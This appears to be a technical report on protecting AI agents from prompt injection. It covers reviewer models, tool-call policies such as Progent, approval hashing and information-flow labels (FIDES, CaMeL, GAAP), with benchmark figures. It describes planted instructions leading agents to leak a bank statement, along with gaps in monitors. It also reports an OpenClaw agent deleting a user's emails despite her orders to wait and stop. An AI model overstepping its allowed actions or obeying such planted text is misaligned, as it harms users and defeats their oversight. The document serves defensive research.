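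### Consent to decisions the user never sees

An approval prompt adds a second check on an action and lets the user authorise something the original request didn't cover. A reviewing model can do the checking, often better than a tired person, but only the user can extend the agent's authority. If the user asked the agent to add a flight to the calendar, the reviewing model can confirm that creating the entry falls within that request. If it mistakenly lets the agent send out the user's bank statement, the user still hasn't agreed to that.

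OpenAI calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. This describes the software accurately but slightly oversimplifies consent, because users sometimes gave permission by answering the prompts that the reviewer now handles. Actions that need fresh agreement, such as paying someone or sending private data to a new recipient, should therefore still go to the user, however accurate the reviewer is.

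Users can agree in advance to let a model check routine actions, provided they know they have agreed. Codex users must enable auto-review in the desktop app's settings and then select it, and OpenAI recommends starting with human approval for most tasks. Claude Code starts new users in auto mode and shows a notice the first time that links to an explanation. Anthropic's default protects people who would otherwise approve everything, but starting a session without changing the default is much weaker evidence of agreement than switching the reviewer on. Showing one notice is still better than approving actions automatically without disclosing it, as some products do.

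Notices about individual decisions mostly concern refusals. Claude Code notifies the user when the reviewer blocks an action and keeps a list from which the user can approve a retry. Codex lets the user approve one retry of the exact action, though the reviewer considers it again and can still refuse. These controls help with needless blocks, which users would probably notice anyway. A wrongly approved action triggers no such alert, and the user may learn of it only by reading back through the session. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer, so the user can check them later. Users could check more easily with a short list of everything the agent sent, bought, shared or deleted, along with the words in the request that supposedly authorised each item.

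Users also need to understand an intervention. OpenAI now pauses work by its Astra models when a monitor detects that the agent may have misread its instructions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare the findings with what they intended, and to leave the task stopped if they can't decide. In some cases, including on phones, the chat ends without a detailed explanation and the user can't resume it. That may prevent harm, but it leaves the user with little information about what the agent had already done.

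In Claude Code, users can turn the reviewer off during a session with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. But users then have to answer all the prompts again, which brings back the fatigue that led to automated review. An "ask" rule is more selective, because it forces a prompt for one kind of action and leaves the rest to the reviewer. However, these rules match a command as it is written, so an agent that phrases the same command differently may not trigger the prompt.

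## How are limits enforced outside the model?

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and direct from a chat app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. It began deleting messages anyway. Willison reproduces her account and a screenshot of the chat, in which she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes while the agent continues. She had to run to the computer to stop it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

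The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version that left out her instruction to wait. No code checked deletions, and her orders to stop were also only text for the model to read. Under Michael and Roesner's classification, a system like this has no known enforcement mechanism and relies on the agent's best efforts.

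A more reliable model would make such failures rarer, but an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding work. Planted instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### A check that every action must pass

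The US Air Force faced a similar problem in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned that any of them might write a program to take control of the machine. The remedy became known as a reference monitor, which is code that decides whether to allow each attempt to use a resource. Every attempt must pass through it, the programs it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to check that it works.

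Yue's instruction met none of these requirements. The agent could delete an email without any code checking the instruction, compaction removed the instruction, and nobody can verify how a model will respond to a sentence. An automated reviewer can meet the first two requirements because it runs outside the agent, but not the third, because nobody can check in advance how it will judge every action.

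Ordinary code outside the model can come closer to guaranteeing that limits hold. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 12 use deterministic enforcement, though three of these rely on asking the user. None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

### Where the check can sit

Developers can put a check in several places between the model and the user's data. The table shows how checks in five of these places apply to the flight errand and the stranger's message.

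| Where the check sits | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy between the agent and its tools | Forwarding the statement, or adding a guest to the calendar entry | Actions that don't pass through the proxy |
| An operating-system sandbox | Opening files outside one folder, or contacting an unapproved site | Harm done through an approved site, such as the user's mail provider |
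| A separate account for the agent | Reading anything the user hasn't shared with that account | Misuse of what the user has shared |
| A credential broker | Stealing the user's token and using it elsewhere | Harmful requests that the broker's rules allow |
| The mail or calendar service, using a narrow token | Any operation outside the token's scope | Misuse within the scope, such as a false calendar entry |

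A proxy is the easiest to add because the user only has to redirect the agent's connections through it. But Anderson thought that adding protection to a system after it was built was unlikely to make it secure, and proxies have the kind of gap he worried about. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the *Progent* proxy can't protect tools built into the agent, because those tools don't use the connections it monitors.

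A sandbox restricts the whole program, whichever tool it uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that a prompt injection might do little harm in a tight sandbox but leak data if the agent can reach many files and stored passwords. Because a web address can carry stolen text, some developers also stop agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

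If the agent has its own account, the user can share a calendar or folder with it as they would with a colleague, and can stop sharing without changing their own password. Some developers also offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts. In this mode, it could look up the flight's departure time but not find the booking.

A credential broker keeps the user's tokens outside the agent's environment. The agent sends a request without a token, and the broker checks the destination, adds the token and forwards the request. Because the model never receives the token, a planted instruction can't make the model reveal it.

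Where a limit was enforced would have mattered in Yue's case. OpenClaw was running shell commands, including one for a program that searches Gmail. A rule about a "delete email" tool might never have matched those commands, and a sandbox would have had to let the agent reach Gmail. A read-only token would have protected the emails, because Gmail would reject any delete request made with it, whatever program sent the request.

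### Rules about tools and their arguments

Progent's rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. For the flight errand, on Saturday 5 December, a simplified policy could be:

```
allow search_mailbox when { since == "2026-11-30" and until == "2026-12-05" }
allow create_event when { guests.length == 0 }
```

The first rule allows searches of this week's mail, and the second allows calendar entries without guests. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A policy can also contain "forbid" rules, which Progent checks first.

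Suppose the stranger's email completely fools the model. The agent might then propose these calls in order.

| Proposed tool call | What the code finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox from 30 November to 5 December | A rule for this tool, with both dates matching | Allowed |
| Send an email to the stranger with the statement attached | No rule for this tool | Refused |
| Create an event with the stranger as a guest and the statement in the description | A rule for this tool, but the guest list isn't empty | Refused |
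| Create an event for the flight, with no guests | A rule for this tool, with its condition met | Allowed |

After each refusal, Progent gives the agent the reason and repeats the user's task, so the agent can still add the flight.

Users don't have to write these rules, because a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and the list of tools before it reads anything from outside. That works if the request makes clear what the task will need, but many requests don't. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more access. The model then has to draft a new policy after reading text that an attacker could have written.

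Ordinary code therefore compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old one refused. To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would refuse. If it finds one, the change needs approval.

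In the to-do example, adding Slack needs approval, but limiting Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't. If a planted instruction leads the model to add a rule for sending email, that change needs approval too. The agent's access can therefore shrink but not grow without the user's approval, even if an attacker misleads the model, though this doesn't protect a user who approves everything.

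### How well the rules work in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a user who automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

Every expansion was approved in the tests, so those results depended mostly on the model drafting sensible rules. The initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would reject malicious addresses. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which is encouraging given concerns about approval fatigue.

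Enforcing limits outside the model has a large drawback on harder tasks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require this, such as logging in when a checkout page requires it, and gives the agents more tools.

| Model | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent | Attacks succeeding without Progent | Attacks succeeding with Progent |
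|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. Li and colleagues found that Progent did not reliably choose the right permissions from a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. Some of the drop in task performance may come from the test setup. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) notes that the software connecting Progent to this benchmark leaves policy updates off by default. If Li and colleagues used that default, they tested fixed policies on tasks that require policy updates. The models are also old, and a newer one might draft better rules.

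Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. They then tried an attack designed for Progent, which presented the harmful action as a routine step that the policy should allow. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, perhaps because its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent.

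That result comes from one handwritten attack on one weak model, and the researchers' company builds security tools of this kind. Anderson questioned similar evidence in 1972, arguing that a system's security is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break into it.

Progent's rules suit tools with named arguments better than a shell, where a single command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the rules to shell commands and found no measurable drop in compromised agents for any of five models. However, its measure counts an agent as compromised even if its attempt to follow a planted instruction fails, so the result doesn't show how many attacks the rules stopped. The rules did clearly reduce the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed, from 54% to 17%.

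Rules can have little downside when people write them for tasks they know. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four monitors for 13 tasks and tested them with real models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack attempts per row.

| Monitor | Model proposed the attacker's action | Action went ahead | Ordinary tasks completed |
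|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| List of allowed tools | 88% | 67% | 99% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 81% | 21% | 100% |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 81% | 22% | 95% |
| Access limited to the task, with a rule for confidential data | 84% | 8% | 99% |

The attacks fooled the model about equally often in every row, so the improvement comes from the monitors. The simple and stricter checks did equally well because these attacks didn't disguise their arguments. Among 33 variants that included tricks such as hiding an extra recipient in a list, the simple checks would have allowed 18, the stricter checks 6, and the monitor limited to the task 1.

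A defense that marked outside text and used a model to look for injections stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-7B, doing better than all four monitors. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the same defense let 10% of attacks through on a smaller model.

### Tying an approval to one action

Code can detect any change to an action after the user approves it by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. Suppose an agent asks to email an itinerary to the user's partner. The code stores a hash of the whole tool call with the approval, which works once and soon expires. Just before sending the email, the code computes the hash again. If the agent has changed the recipient or a word of the message, the hashes won't match, and the code must ask the user again.

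The hash has to cover everything that determines what the approved action does. If it includes the attachment's name but not its contents, the agent could replace the itinerary with a bank statement under the same file name after the user has approved it. Approving the command "python3 setup.py" also gives little protection if the agent can still edit setup.py.

European banks already tie approval to a specific action. Under EU rules that took effect in 2019, the code that authorises an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates it. This helps only if the customer reads the amount and the payee.

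An attacker who controls an agent can also make it keep asking until the user gives in. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with a reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful requests but does worse when tired or pestered. With no monitor behind the reviewer, the attacker always got a severe action approved eventually. Even a reviewer who never tired failed 92.6% of the time. Allowing the agent one request per task and automatically refusing the rest reduced severe actions to 17.3%. The simulated reviewer was initially far more alert than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, so real people would probably do worse.

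### When one agent passes work to another

When an agent hands part of a task to a helper, the helper should get only the access that its job requires. If it inherits all of the main agent's access, an attacker who plants an instruction in something either one reads can use all of it. A helper looking for a flight's departure time needs to read this week's mail but not the calendar, and its access should end when it reports back.

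This limits what the stranger's email can do through the helper, but the helper may repeat the planted instruction in its report, so the main agent's own calls still need checking. Progent can apply one policy to a whole group of agents or a separate policy to each. Shi and colleagues tested the single policy on a coordinator with six specialist helpers, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

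Agents that work across different companies' services need tokens that those services accept. Token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, lets software trade one token for another that can name both the user and the agent acting for them. The new token can grant less access than the old one, but the issuing service determines how much less. Another extension, from 2023, lets software request permission for something as specific as one payment of a stated amount to a stated payee. Each extension helps only if the service involved supports it.

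The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Since June 2025, its authorisation rules have required a tool's server to reject tokens issued for a different server, and have forbidden it to pass an agent's token on to another service. These rules are meant to keep a server from becoming a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that the protocol's security controls depend on how carefully developers implement them.

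The Forum thinks existing frameworks from NIST, the US standards institute, are still relevant to the infrastructure around agents. But in June 2026 it listed identity management for agents among the problems that need more research. It also sees a problem with ending an agent's access after each task, because people want agents to do recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

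### What a monitor will allow

A monitor only enforces the policy it is given, so even a perfect one would have let OpenClaw delete the same emails if its policy allowed deleting mail. Similarly, if a token grants access to a whole mailbox, storing it securely in a broker doesn't narrow that access.

Missing rules also make a monitor less effective. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent entirely under an attacker's control and scored the worst harm from 0 to 10. With every rule in place, the monitor limited to the task kept the average score at 0.69. The average rose to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and to 3.21 when the chance was 60%.

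Even a complete policy leaves some attacks possible. In the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the attacks that got past the strictest monitor all came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The attack worked in all 12 attempts. Monitors that check actions also can't stop a misleading summary, because the agent can write one without calling a tool.

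The stranger could similarly disrupt the flight errand by sending a fake notice that the departure has moved to the evening. The policy allows a calendar entry for any departure time, because only the airline's email gives the correct one. A monitor that receives only the finished tool call can't detect whether the time came from the airline or the stranger. Narisetty and colleagues describe tasks like this, in which outside text has to determine the action, as the deepest open problem for these defences.

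## Can tracking where data came from stop injected instructions?

Suppose a user has given an assistant permission to send email, and the assistant tries to forward the user's bank statement. A check on each tool call will allow this unless someone has written a rule about bank statements or unfamiliar addresses. Forwarding it is wrong because the bank sent the statement only to the user and the address came from a stranger's message, but the finished call shows neither fact.

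Information flow control labels each piece of data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels through every step, and uses them to decide which actions to block. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, regardless of its content.

Labels can also catch a leak that no attacker caused. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered email. Alex's inbox has a preview of the quarter's sales from Priya and a message from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to know them yet. The agent is allowed to read both messages and to reply to Marco, so checking each action separately would let it send him the numbers.

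### Two labels and one rule

An integrity label records who could have influenced a value. The simplest version has two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records who may read the value. For email, software can work out the confidentiality label from the message's header. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) suggest counting the sender and the recipients as the readers.

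When a model or program makes a new value z from x and y, z is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy of the two, and only people who may read both may read z. With I for integrity and R for the set of readers,

I(z) = T if I(x) = T and I(y) = T, and otherwise I(z) = U;

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

A reply based on both of Alex's messages therefore has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Marco isn't in that set, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in on her message, the agent could send it without asking.

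Now consider a tool call that would send data d to a set of people P. The model chose the call in a context c, which is everything it has read so far. In its strict form, the rule allows the call only if

I(c) = T,

I(a) = T for every argument a that the tool's policy requires to be trusted, and

P ⊆ R(d).

In other words, outsiders' text must not have influenced the decision or its sensitive details, and every recipient must already be allowed to read the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the reader test to the Bell–LaPadula model and the trust tests to the Biba model, two classic computer security models.

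The table applies the rule to the flight errand, assuming that the stranger's message completely misleads the model.

| Step | Label of everything read so far | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the flight to go in the calendar | Trusted; anyone may read it | No action yet |
| The assistant reads the week's mail, including messages from the airline and the stranger | Untrusted; {user, airline} ∩ {user, stranger} = {user} | Allowed, because reading changes nothing |
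| Following the stranger's instruction, it opens the bank's statement | Untrusted; {user} ∩ {user, bank} = {user} | Allowed for the same reason |
| It proposes emailing the statement to the stranger | Unchanged | Blocked: untrusted context, and the stranger is not in {user} |
| It proposes a calendar entry for the flight | Unchanged | Blocked: untrusted context, although only the user would read the entry |

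The forwarding fails both the trust and confidentiality checks, without anyone having to write a rule about bank statements. But the flight entry fails too, because the assistant had read outsiders' messages before proposing it, and a single untrusted message lowers the trust label on everything the assistant does afterwards.

The strict rule would also block some things the user plainly asked for. For example, it would stop the assistant from sending the statement to the user's accountant, because the accountant isn't among the people the bank wrote to. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues therefore require only that the decision came from a trusted context or that every recipient may already read the data. This lets the user share the statement with someone new, but a stranger's text can't cause the assistant to do so.

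The relaxed rule prevents fewer of the user's own oversights. The strict rule would keep the flight to a job interview off the team's shared calendar, because the airline wrote only to the user. The relaxed rule would allow the flight on the calendar if the decision to put it there came from the user's request alone.

### Keeping outsiders' text away from the planner

The flight entry could pass if the model that chose it hadn't read any of the week's mail. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, and in 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL on that idea. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe how it works. A planner model receives the user's request and writes a complete program before the assistant opens anything. A second, quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. An interpreter,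 which is ordinary code, then runs the program. For the errand, a simplified program might be:

```
messages = search_mailbox("2026-11-30", "2026-12-05")
flight = ask_quarantined_model("Find the flight number and time", messages)
create_event(title=flight.number, start=flight.time, guests=[])
```

The stranger's message can mislead the quarantined model into returning the wrong time, but it can't add a line that sends email, because the planner had finished before the message was opened.

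The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks that record against the tool's policy before each call. Girrens and Wang point out that such policies can be more specific than a two-level label. For example, they can require that an argument come from a trusted source. But the protection then depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly.

A program written in advance has to handle everything the assistant might find. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a cookie notice or an unexpected window can appear at any point. The programs needed 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 for the tasks in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the separation, the adapted system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. The paper's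 headline figure of 57% is the five-attempt result, so a user would need a way to pick the attempt that worked.

CaMeL did even worse on AgentDyn, the benchmark from Li and colleagues whose tasks require an agent to change its plan. It completed none of them, according to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The same researchers found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, so newer models don't necessarily help.

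FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. In the errand, the planner would receive a list of messages with the contents hidden, have a quarantined model extract the flight details into a new variable, and pass that variable to the calendar tool. The planner's context stays trusted throughout. The policy can then allow an untrusted departure time but require a trusted guest list, which closes the route through calendar invitations.

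Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without information from a message. If the user asks it to add any meeting that someone has requested, it must first check whether the message contains a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction, and a policy may allow the planner to read that answer. The planner can also open the whole message, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the checks will block many of its later actions.

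### What the checks cost in tasks and approvals

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its label checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the guarantee, and hiding text in variables mainly helps the agent complete tasks despite them. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the share of tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads.

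| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Next step depends on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Travel is the exception because many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as nothing leaks, so hiding the text only gave GPT-4o more chances to confuse its variables. With o1, then a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

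The zero is also partly due to how the researchers set the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that anyone could label the data correctly without knowing the attacks.

All these results are now old. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues retested FIDES with GPT-5 and let the agents ask for approval whenever a call failed a check. They compared it with PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES, which enforces the same rules but tells the planner what they are, along with the current label of its context. Before opening a hidden message, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the message, as in the earlier example of an email listing ten tasks. If no consequential actions remain, it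 can open the message without asking. In one run, it opened an email just to show the user a password reset link.

| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with none | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asking before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
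| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the ordinary agent did with 52. When it could ask for approval, it did so about once for every 11 tasks it completed, while FIDES asked about once for every two. Better wording of prompts is unlikely to reduce approvals nearly as much.

The improvement depends on the model, though. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed about three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks with no approvals. The counts also exclude failed tasks. In most of those, the agent kept attempting calls that failed the checks, so real users would get more prompts than the table shows.

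No attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the researchers assumed that the person would refuse any call an attacker had caused. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment would have failed to do this. People may well pay closer attention when they see seven prompts instead of 52, but nobody has tested this with PRUDENTIA.

On another benchmark, WASP, a browser agent had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated websites that contained planted instructions. The instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of runs, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals from a person. These are close to ideal conditions, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

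Label checks reduce task completion much more when nobody can grant an exception. SPA, which Girrens and Wang described in August 2026, writes its whole plan first and rejects the plan if any step breaks the rules. They tested it on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. Turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks it completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.4% to zero. Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, and the checks stopped the remaining four, all in the same banking task.

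SPA is stricter than FIDES because it rejects a call to a tool that needs trusted input if even one argument is untrusted. If its calendar tool had such a policy, SPA would reject the flight entry because the time came from an email. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each argument, which FIDES already does. The test may also understate the value of the checks, because the attack planted instructions. An attacker could instead change only the account number on an invoice, without giving any instruction, and an agent following a fixed plan would still pay the wrong account.

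SPA also keeps labels on data that the agent saves. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to remember an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If the saved invoice loses its label, the agent will trust an attacker's account number as if it came from its own notes.

### Letting the user decide who may know what

Stanley and colleagues' system, GAAP, tracks only the disclosure of private data. The agent writes its plan as a list of simple instructions, and ordinary code tracks each private item through the plan. Before a call discloses an item to someone new, GAAP prompts the user for permission, for example to email the contents of a particular file to a particular address. It saves the answer for that item and recipient, and the user can change it later.

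GAAP also assumes less than the other systems, because it doesn't require the request, the incoming data or even the model to be free of an attacker's influence. If the stranger's message took over the agent completely, GAAP would still ask the user before the bank statement could go to the stranger's address. However, GAAP has no integrity labels. It wouldn't stop the stranger from planting a false appointment or deleting mail, since neither discloses anything.

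GAAP keeps track of which private data other companies already have. Suppose the assistant checks the user in for the flight and gives the airline a passport number. A week later, the user asks the assistant to email the check-in confirmation to a friend. GAAP's log shows that the airline has the passport number, so the confirmation may contain it, a risk few people would think of themselves. GAAP therefore asks the user whether the friend may have the number.

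GAAP also avoids the main weakness of CaMeL's fixed program. With the user's permission, the first plan can pass selected results to the model, which then writes another plan. Everything in the new plan carries the labels of what the model received. With GPT-5.6 Sol, GAAP completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent on AgentDojo and 10% fewer on AgentDyn. The researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so these results show how the design affects task completion but not how well it protects users.

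The researchers tested GAAP's protection on 20 tasks of their own, each with seven kinds of attack. None of the attacks obtained private data. When a model judged each tool call instead, five of the seven kinds succeeded on at least some tasks. The researchers answered GAAP's questions themselves, mostly with permissions they had set in advance, so GAAP's result also assumes a user who answers correctly.

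Over 100 tasks, GAAP averaged 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't save the answers. With saved answers, nearly half of the questions were about what the model could read, because GAAP counts the company that runs the model as a recipient. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers probably applied more often than they would for someone with more varied tasks. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as the undefended agent and averaged 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

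### What the labels can't stop

Labels don't show whether an outsider's text is true. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the airline's message and the stranger's fake notice of a later departure are both untrusted, so a policy that accepts the departure time from one also accepts it from the other. A finer integrity label could list everyone who might have written a value. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a policy could require the departure time to come from the airline's address.

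But that works only if the quarantined model reads the airline's message separately. If it reads the whole week's mail at once, the label on its answer lists every sender, and code can't determine which sender's text produced the time.

In one such failure from GAAP's tests, a plan told the quarantined model to find the most recent email about resetting a password for a service called TechServices. The model picked a message from an unsafe AOL address, and the rest of the plan used it without checking it. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. They didn't count attacks that only altered text as successes, so their result of zero successful attacks doesn't mean that the user always received accurate information. Foerster and colleagues found that false information on a screen could steer a fixed program into a branch that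 suited the attacker, and the extra checks they tried didn't reliably prevent this.

Another gap is that CaMeL, FIDES, PRUDENTIA and SPA all trust the user's entire request, including any text pasted into it. In PRUDENTIA, endorsing a message or document without reading it creates the same gap.

Refusing to follow documents isn't a good answer either, because users do ask agents to do this. In Costa and colleagues' test, many of the banking tasks required reading a file and acting on it, and FIDES blocked them by design. A yes-or-no answer helps only when the planner can list the possible next steps in advance. GAAP can make a new plan partway through, but it still writes some instructions too early. In one shopping task, the plan included an instruction never to attempt the checkout twice, so the agent didn't try again when the shop required a one-time code and a second attempt.

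A planner can also make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. In one banking task, the user asked FIDES to change their password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking further. The context was still trusted, so the action passed every check, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

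Finally, an agent can reveal private information through its choice of actions. If it contacts a lender only when the bank statement shows an overdraft, the lender learns something about the account without receiving any of the statement. GAAP and SPA therefore apply a condition's labels to the steps that depend on it. FIDES doesn't, because Costa and colleagues judged that a complete ban on such leaks would stop an agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders after reading private data.

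### Who could supply the labels?

Users can't realistically label every message, file and tool. Michael and Roesner found that in research systems of this kind, users often label their own request but not outside data or tools, and that commercial agents rarely use such formal rules. Someone else has to supply most of the labels, and the services that hold the data are best placed to do it. For example, a mail provider has records of who sent and received a message, and a file service has records of who can open a folder.

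Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results that GitHub's connector returns. The labels mark material from public projects as public and untrusted, and material from private projects as private and trusted. This simple scheme would wrongly trust an outsider's text that a colleague had pasted into a private project. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels for services that don't provide them, but a developer has to write a labelling function for each tool and choose or write a policy. Software can also infer cautious labels from general properties that tools declare, such as whether they only read data.

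Good tool descriptions also make the user's decisions easier. Without descriptions of the file and email tools, GAAP has to prompt the user about sharing "all filesystem contents" with "all entities of the email server". With a short description of each tool, the prompt can name one file and one address. Stanley and colleagues say that a description takes minutes to write, and they propose a public library of descriptions that anyone could inspect. The user would then have to supply only what nobody else knows, such as whether an address belongs to their accountant.

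A missing label matters most when the software treats unlabelled tools as safe. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers, which treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. A developer who forgot to label the mail tool would get no protection from the stranger's message and would see no sign of the mistake in normal use. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. That would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, but it would also block or interrupt a lot of harmless work until developers had labelled their tools.

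## What can users control in the products they have?

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues counted the security controls in 21 agent products. The common ones were scope settings, such as which folders an agent could open (16 products), approval prompts (15), and written policies (14). None of the products let users mark which data to trust, a more complex control that eight of the research papers the team reviewed proposed.

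The last figure makes the products look easier to control than they were. They mostly relied on plain-language policies, such as those in Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, which work only if the model follows them. Scope settings also varied widely, from Codex, which ran in a container without network access, to Aider, another coding agent, which had no sandbox.

Parts of the count are out of date. Auto mode now checks actions against the user's request. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow an agent's scope as well as widen it, but by November Microsoft was previewing one for companies. The count of zero for labels still holds for ordinary users, because Microsoft's experimental labels are a tool for developers.

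### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner sort permission systems by how the user states a limit, how software turns it into an internal policy, and what enforces that policy. Suppose a user never wants an assistant to email strangers. If the user picks "never" from a menu, the software can apply that choice directly. If the user types a sentence, a model usually has to translate it. If the user states no limit, the software can only guess one from the request.

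The table compares how users could state limits in the 21 research systems and in five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried themselves.

| How users state a limit | Research systems | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| They can't | 5 | ChatGPT's agent mode |
| Plain language | 6 | None |
| A choice of fixed options | 5 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT's chat mode |
| Security labels | 3 | None |
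| Structured rules about actions and conditions | 2 | None |
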